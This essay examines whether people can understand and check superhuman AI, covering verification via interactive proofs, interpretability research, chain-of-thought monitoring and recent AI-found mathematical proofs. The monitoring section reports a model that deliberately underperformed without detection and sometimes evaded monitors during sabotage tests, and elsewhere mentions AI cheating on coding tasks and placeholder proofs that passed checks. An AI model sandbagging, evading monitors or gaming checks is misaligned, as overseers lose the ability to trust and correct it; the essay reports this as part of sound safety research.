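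One of Wolfram's favourite examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when both the others are white. Repeating this produces a growing triangle, and the colours down its middle look as random as coin tosses. Proving that a process has no shortcut is difficult, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether the middle column has one.

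Wolfram's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* claims that almost any process that isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. If so, a brain has no superior kind of computation that would let it reliably predict what a storm will do before it happens. Wolfram describes the weather as an "alien intelligence". His claim about computation is a hypothesis based largely on experiments with small programs, not a theorem.

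Even if Wolfram is right, irreducibility has little to do with capability. Rule 30 and storms would both be irreducible, but neither has goals to achieve, so neither is intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense. Irreducibility would make a superhuman mind unpredictable in its details, but it would do the same to many things that are not minds.

People can also know some things about an irreducible process without running it. Nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of the billionth cell in Rule 30's middle column, but people can prove from the rule that the cells at the triangle's two edges are always black. And a very long process may produce an answer that people can check quickly.

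### Finding an answer and checking it

Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try each prime number in turn. Once you are told the answer is 89 and 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

The difference is far greater for large numbers. In 2020, researchers found the factors of a 250-digit number, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. A person could check their answer with a pencil in a few days, since it takes fewer than 16,000 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions.

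There might still be a fast way to find factors on an ordinary computer. Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that nobody can rule this out without proving that P is not equal to NP. This conjecture says that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

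For problems like factoring, a weak mind can check the work of a much stronger one. A superintelligence might find the factors by a method no human could follow, and a schoolchild with a calculator program could confirm they were right. Other claims are harder to check. To confirm that White can force a win in a long chess ending, it seems someone would have to consider every possible reply by Black, then every reply to White's next move, and so on.

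### The colour-blind examiner

A checker can sometimes get round this difficulty by asking questions. Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* gives the example of Peggy, who has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Victor, who is colour-blind, can't tell them apart. To test her claim that they differ, he shows her one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. Then he shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them.

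Peggy can always answer correctly if the balls are different colours, but if they are the same, she can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time. Her chance of guessing correctly in ten rounds out of ten is one in 1,024, and in 20 out of 20 it is about one in a million. If she gets them all right, Victor has excellent evidence that the balls are different, even though he still can't see any difference himself.

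Victor learns from the dialogue only that the balls differ in colour, not which one is red. For this reason, the Weizmann Institute's *Showing without Telling* calls a similar test with coloured cards a "zero-knowledge proof".

Aaronson describes a more mathematical version with an all-powerful wizard, Merlin, and a sceptical king, Arthur. Merlin claims that two networks of about 10,000 points are different, and not the same network with its points rearranged. Arthur secretly picks one, shuffles its points and asks Merlin which one it was. Merlin can always tell if the networks are different, but has to guess if they are the same.

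Aaronson notes that this works only if Merlin can't peek into Arthur's study. With a real superintelligence, that assumption could be the weakest part of the test. A machine like Yudkowsky's imaginary computer, which turned its transistors into a radio, might find a way to peek.

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, proved exactly how much a checker can verify by asking questions. His theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, means that a checker with limited time can question an all-powerful prover he doesn't trust and verify the answer to any problem that a computer with limited memory could solve, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. (Here "limited" means that the time or memory does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.) These problems include working out which player can force a win in many board games,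 on boards of any size, as long as the games don't go on for too many moves. The prover could therefore convince the checker that White can force a win in such a game without showing him every line of play.

The method works because a lie about a formula is easy to catch. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. If Merlin describes the wrong line, and Arthur compares it with the right one at a point chosen at random from a million, Arthur will miss the lie at most one time in a million. Shamir's proof turns the claim about the game into a claim about a more complicated formula. A series of random questions then reduces that claim to a calculation Arthur can do himself.

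All this requires a claim that people can state exactly, such as "White can force a win within 200 moves." The claim "this policy would make people happier" is not exact enough.

### Knowing that something is true, but not why

Someone can check that a claim is true without understanding why. Arthur becomes almost certain that the two networks are different, but he learns nothing about what makes them different. If someone gave him a third network, he would have to go back to Merlin. He also can't use what he has learned to convince anyone else, because a sceptic who read a record of the conversation could suspect that he and Merlin had agreed the answers beforehand.

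Likewise, once a computer has checked a proof, including one found by an AI, mathematicians can be sure of the theorem before anyone understands the proof.

Sometimes it is enough to know that an AI's answer is correct. Someone who only needs the factors of a large number doesn't have to know how the AI found them. But if an AI designed a bridge and proved to the engineers that it would stand, they might still not know which beams they could safely move if the river changed course. They would then have to ask the AI for a new design and check that one too.

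## How well do people understand the inside of today's AI systems?

Engineers who could not follow an AI's design for a bridge might try looking inside the AI to see how it arrived at the design. But the developers of today's large language models don't know how the models do most of what they do, even though they can see everything inside them. A large language model is a neural network containing billions of numbers, and its developers can read any of them, change it and run the model again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

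Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic. It multiplies the signals it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The weights start out random. During training, a network of these neurons reads text and gives a probability for every possible next word. A program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next word more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, the network can translate French. The developers wrote the program that adjusts the weights, but no one wrote the method for translating French, so there is no design to consult. Such methods "arrive inscrutable to us", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), about its own Claude models.

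To find out how a network translates, researchers have to study it much as biologists study an animal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, whose simple principles produce intricate mechanisms.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic recovered some of the methods that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the technique. Researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model, using up to 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Only a small number of features are active at any moment, and people can often tell what one stands for, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers map which features influenced which others, then remove the less important ones to make the map readable.

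The map describes an imitation of Claude, so the researchers check it against Claude itself. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and switched on the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, from a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

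The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school, but the tracing showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people write, but learned to do sums separately, without such examples to copy. Its answer resembles the explanations that split-brain patients make up for their own actions.

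People can use what the researchers found to answer new questions, so it counts as comprehension and not just a record of steps. The feature for "6 plus 9" also became active when the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", which should make the last digit an 8, and the model predicted 1998.

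But tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. The maps also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, which is a large part of how language models work.

A plausible explanation of a network can also be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods produce equally convincing explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Tests such as the one with the journal give better evidence than a tidy map,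 because their predictions can fail. That evidence is not conclusive, since the paper's warning includes some causal methods.

### Can people read single neurons?

Researchers built these imitation networks because the original neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several unrelated concepts.

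In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from China that anyone can download, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

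When a neuron responds to things that look unrelated, those responses often have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy". Later in training, it also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to two unrelated things.

The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata says, because it depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak signals count. In a more formal test of a related model, Cammarata's colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Using only the description, another AI could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the task was easier because the passages it had to rule out were random text. The descriptions were also good enough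 for a harder test, which was to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's answer as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The software is called John the Ripper, and the Bible question is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

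Part of this was already known. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could trace a model's behaviour through about as few neurons as learned features. All these results come from models that outsiders can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the methods work on models with secret designs, but expects that at least some of them will.

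Even if researchers could label every neuron correctly, they might not understand the network, just as someone who knows every employee's job at a large company may have no idea why it closed a factory. The researchers would still be better off than Susan with her simulation, because they would know from the labels what each step was about.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

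Reading what a model writes is much easier than studying its neurons. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in ordinary language, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The example of the carried 1 shows that a model's account of its own method can be clear, sensible and false, but the model wrote that account after it had answered. Reasoning written before the answer can help produce it.

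Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a puzzle to test whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes down. The model has to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the new arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If its final answer follows from the wrong arrangement, the model must be relying on the written text.

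The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the altered step only 16–18% of the time. The largest that Xin tested, with 14 billion, did so 97–100% of the time. Small models lose track of the letters even without an altered step, which explains part of the difference. But even on problems where their own earlier steps had been right, the smallest models followed the altered step only about 40% of the time. When Xin made the models answer without writing anything first, even the capable ones did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

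When a model can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning it does write may leave out something important. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, many researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who overhears an answer may then find good reasons for it and keep it because of them. But a teacher who heard only those reasons would still be missing the most important fact about why she changed her mind, which is that she overheard the answer.

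It can also be hard to tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each written step affected the answer and tried to identify the important steps from the text alone. This worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. A reader could therefore understand every sentence of a correct solution without knowing which ones the answer depended on.

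For many safety purposes, people only need to notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests in which a second AI reads a model's reasoning and tries to detect problems, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. Most leading models were "fairly monitorable". Reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at what the models did, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Monitoring worked poorly on one test, which checked whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

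### Small networks are opaque too

Very weak networks can be as hard to understand as strong ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with only 512 neurons, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* compares to a tiny version of GPT. They scored how well a person could interpret each neuron, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the person could not suggest what the neuron was for.

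Cammarata also retrained an old image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. With a better internal design, but the same size and training pictures, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. They had been hard to interpret because of the network's design, not because the network was too capable for people to understand.

Today's AI systems are opaque mainly because training produced their methods, whereas engineers wrote the method a pocket calculator uses. This opacity doesn't show that a system has an intellect beyond ours, because even the model with 512 neurons is opaque in this way.

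### Does understanding get harder as models improve?

Opacity could start with training and still get worse as models become more capable. One reason is that a larger network has more parts to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost as good. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but still a greater number of them.

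| Family of models | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per word or fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person who read one neuron's label per second would need about four hours to read the labels for a single word in the smallest Gemma model, and more than three days in the largest. Software could do much of this reading, and many of the labels would concern the same few ideas. Larger models may also be easier to understand in some ways. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for different languages more often than a smaller model did, so a researcher who worked out a feature in English would more often understand it in French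 as well.

The evidence on written reasoning is more worrying. A larger model can do more computation between one written word and the next, so it may not need to write as much. In Xin's puzzle, the smallest Qwen3 model with full training solved 9% of the two-swap problems without writing any steps, and the largest solved 58%. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that, at equal ability, a smaller model that wrote more was easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less. It trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

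In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning to see whether it helped them reach the right answer. Across more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 models, reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that the link between ability and readable reasoning was weak and varied by subject and model.

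The newest models have strengthened the worry. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fuller report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

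These models may differ from their predecessors in more than capability. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that models might also drift away from readable language if companies increasingly rewarded them only for correct answers, since nothing would then encourage them to write clearly. In OpenAI's tests later that year, this kind of training had not made reasoning noticeably harder to monitor at the scale the company was then using.

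A model that writes down less of its reasoning is harder to check, but the unwritten steps aren't necessarily harder to understand. A pupil who is good at arithmetic stops writing down the digits she carries. Her teacher can no longer see where a mistake came from, although he would understand every step if she told him. Astra's skill at evading monitors shows that a model can keep its reasoning out of what it writes, but it doesn't show that people could never follow that reasoning.

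To find reasoning that a model doesn't write down, researchers have to look inside it. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work. It now puts more effort into detecting and explaining misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's words. This work may not require understanding the whole network, just as a doctor can find a blocked artery without knowing how the brain produces speech.

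## Can people understand what AI systems discover?

People can study a model's results even if its reasoning is hidden. AI systems have found game strategies and mathematical proofs that no human had discovered, so people can now test whether any of these are unteachable. A result is teachable if people who have studied it can use it to answer new questions.

### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fourth. Players generally avoided such moves because the opponent could reply along the fourth line and secure a lot of territory at the side. The move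 astonished the professionals watching, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000.

The move was unpredictable, but people could learn why it worked. Professionals who studied the game afterwards could see that the stone strengthened AlphaGo's position in the centre and worked well with its stones elsewhere. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that AlphaGo had rated equally unlikely, and people don't take this as evidence that his thinking was beyond AlphaGo's understanding.

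Go programs also changed players' minds about invading a corner early in the game. Teachers used to warn against this because the invader gains only a little territory, while the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The programs left out a pair of moves that players had usually added to finish the corner sequence. Without those moves, the wall keeps weaknesses that the invader can attack later. Professionals worked this out, and the early invasion became common.

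Two studies measured how Go programs have affected human play, using a strong program to judge the quality of moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players made better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman programs appeared. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that the improvement was greatest early in the game. Players can also memorise a program's moves most easily at that stage, so some of the improvement may be closer to "rules without reasons" than to comprehension.

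### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A better test would give players positions they had not seen before. Schut and colleagues (2023) did this for chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from slightly worse ones it had considered. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept those more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To check that a concept could be taught, they also trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested whether that version's choices improved in other positions.

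Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves, with the lines of play it had calculated, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on these than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging, since the concepts had no names and nobody had explained them to the grandmasters in words. But each player saw only a dozen or so positions at each stage, so a gain of 6 points means solving about one extra position. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. And because the researchers had discarded any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, the study shows only that some of AlphaZero's new ideas are teachable.

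### A proof of 17 million lines

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that mathematics may have just had its own move 37. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

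On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of writing an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

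A computer check shows only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so people also have to make sure it is the right statement. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated attempt to translate a different AI proof into Lean, in which the program filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two tools confirmed Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. The communities certified the proof the day after its release.

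Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone could have read the proof. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter version in two editions, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who read one line a minute, for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, would need the following times:

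| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | About 140 working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | Two and a half working years |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | About 32 working weeks |

In practice, no one person could read the original proof, but that changed in less than a week. Its length was a poor guide to how hard the theorem is to explain. Alpöge first said that Claude's attempts at a readable text were more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke and admitted that the true one was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He added that most of the text was probably unnecessary.

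The compact edition is not the easiest one to follow, which is why there is also a readable edition four times as long.

### How far have people understood it?

Mathematicians already know roughly how the argument works. It concerns a kind of volume in a space with a great many dimensions. One part of the proof sets an upper limit on this volume. Another part sets a lower limit, for much the same reason that a nonzero whole number must be at least 1 away from zero. Both limits contain the same enormous quantity, and comparing them cancels it out. This leaves a limit on how far the primes can stray from the estimate, which is tight enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

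It is much harder to see why each of those parts is true. With help from three AI systems, Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 265-page working guide ready two days after the announcement. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements in more familiar terms, but doesn't fully prove any of them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

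Alpöge didn't fully understand the argument either. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he wrote that he was presenting it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. His expertise had guided the early attempts, but near the end Claude's work went beyond it.

The proof may be difficult mostly because it draws on so much. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". One early step builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem decades ago. Specialists understand each branch of number theory involved, though hardly anyone knows them all. If the proof contains nothing unfamiliar to every specialist, they could divide it up and explain their parts to one another, but nobody can be sure of this until they have done it.

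Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist talk about the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded its million-dollar prize for a solution. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that a computer check alone does not satisfy the institute's rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

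### From one answer to a general method

People now fully understand some other AI proofs. One concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, in which no number divides another. The mathematician Paul Erdős gave each number a weight that shrinks as the number grows. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if a primitive set contains only very large numbers, its total weight can't be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman, an expert on these sets, had worked on the problem for years before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved it earlier in 2026, using an approach that specialists had overlooked since 1935.

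Lichtman, Terence Tao and several others turned the idea into a general method, which one can picture as a random walk. The walk starts at a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. From 12, for example, it has a 28% chance of dividing by 2, a 28% chance of dividing by 4, and a 44% chance of dividing by 3. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can land on a primitive set at most once. The chances of its landing on the different members of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof connects these chances with Erdős's weights.

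The mathematicians used the method to settle a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a short new proof of a theorem Lichtman proved in his doctorate. They had AI help with some of this, but they wrote and checked the final proofs themselves. This is good evidence that they understood the method, because they used it to answer questions the original proof did not cover.

Mathematicians also quickly took up another AI result on an Erdős problem. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it, using tools from a distant branch of number theory. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into more familiar language. According to Park, human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before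 other mathematicians could absorb it.

### An exposition within weeks

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, is about formulas that turn a long list of yes-or-no inputs into a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the formula isn't too complicated and its result varies a reasonable amount, at least one input must noticeably influence the result. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an unreleased Claude model. The proof shows that at least one input has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶, where *d* measures how complicated the formula is. If *d* is 10, that is roughly one in a million, even with trillions of inputs.

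The result limits what quantum computers can do. A formula of this kind gives the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes". An ordinary computer can read the most influential input, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the answer is almost settled. So for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer readings than an ordinary computer needs.

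In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the AI's proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because the proof assistant Lean had checked it and other experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of them, from MIT and Stanford, had already written an exposition. As in many sciences, a few specialists understand the result and everyone else relies on them.

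### When the explanation is the problem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, with a looser limit on the error in estimating the number of primes. For primes up to 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, the original hypothesis limits the error to about 10⁸, while the version OpenAI proved allows about 10¹⁴. Specialists had worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It combined known ideas in a way nobody had thought of, although specialists had expected any proof to need new concepts.

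Before the end of the month, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adapted the argument to get a tighter limit. This would normally be a good sign that people understood the argument, but an AI system helped search for the improvements, so it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human.

Other results in the release were much harder to follow. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is hard to find even a good approximate answer. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she described the paper as so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, and called the new construction at its centre "alien craziness".

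She wrote this on the day of the release, so it shows only that the proof was baffling at first sight. She had already identified the new part and used another AI to piece together a reasonable statement of what it did from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought there might be another proof with a more natural construction.

*Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) criticizes most of the 722 papers OpenAI uploaded as unreadable. By mid-October, OpenAI had withdrawn at least three and corrected twelve more, so a reader who can't follow a proof may have found a mistake. Checking the proof in Lean can rule this out, but fewer than half of the results had been checked that way.

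Today's AI systems seem to be much better at finding proofs than at explaining them. Tao (2026) finds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most interesting ones. They also leave out the signs of effort that tell a reader where to slow down, such as an apologetic remark or unusually careful working. People who can't understand a result from a bad explanation may still understand it from a good one.

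### Fifty years of the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a similar problem long before modern AI, with Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976.

The strategy is easy to follow. Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a long list of small arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one. They then used a computer to show that any map containing one of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. All smaller maps can, because this map is the smallest that can't. It can therefore be coloured with four colours too, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five.

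The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted this proof were relying on something like an experiment, because no human could check all of it. In the 1990s other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in which a computer checked the whole argument, not just the cases. Nobody has found a proof that people can check by hand. People can understand the strategy for proving that four colours are enough, but the proof still depends on hundreds of cases that a computer has checked.

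This is the best example so far of a result that has resisted explanation despite sustained work. The chess wins of more than 500 moves are similar. In both cases, a simple program produced the obscure part by working through a huge number of possibilities. So a result that doesn't come from a superior mind can still be hard to explain, possibly just because it is true for a great many separate reasons.

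Mathematicians have not been stuck on any of the new AI proofs for nearly as long. They have had most of them for only weeks or months, and they have come to understand several of the ones they studied hardest. The Riemann and Unique Games proofs may be exceptions, but it is too early to tell.

### Does understanding follow discovery?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They consider solving problems only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

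Tao, one of the signatories, had explained in August how problems could be solved without advancing human understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop new ideas, which other people then learned and used, so the number of solutions was a reasonable measure of progress in understanding. An AI system can produce a correct solution without anyone learning anything from it. Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and the Riemann proof arrived three months later.

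In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so Alpöge's 17 million lines don't count. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The lines still show that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so anyone whose work depends on it can rely on it.

A more optimistic view is that understanding usually comes after discovery, sometimes long after. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula of the usual kind can solve equations containing *x*⁵. The argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, and Évariste Galois later showed which equations such formulas can solve, and why. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have largely forgotten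 Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Alpöge expects something similar for his own proof, and predicted that others would greatly simplify it, probably right away. The version that appeared five days later suggests he was right at least about the length.

History may be a poor guide here because discovery has become so much faster. If a team of experts spent two weeks on each of the 377 results that Quanta Magazine counted in OpenAI's October release, the work would take more than fourteen years. Tao calls the likely result "proof indigestion". AI could help people digest proofs as well as find them, as it did for Rubinstein and Moshkovitz, but readers still have to do the learning themselves.

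There may also be fewer people able to understand what AI systems discover. Park argues that a proof is a product, while understanding is a capacity that takes years of training to build. American universities have been cutting that training, and Harvard has more than halved its intake of doctoral students in mathematics. If nobody trained specialists any more, a theorem that a well-trained specialist could learn in a month might become incomprehensible in practice, even though the theorem would be no harder and AI systems no more capable.

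### Why stronger minds could be different

All these results answer questions that people had already asked. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the rules of chess and Go are far older. A much more capable mind might find its most important results by asking questions that people could not form. Nothing so far tests whether people could understand those results.

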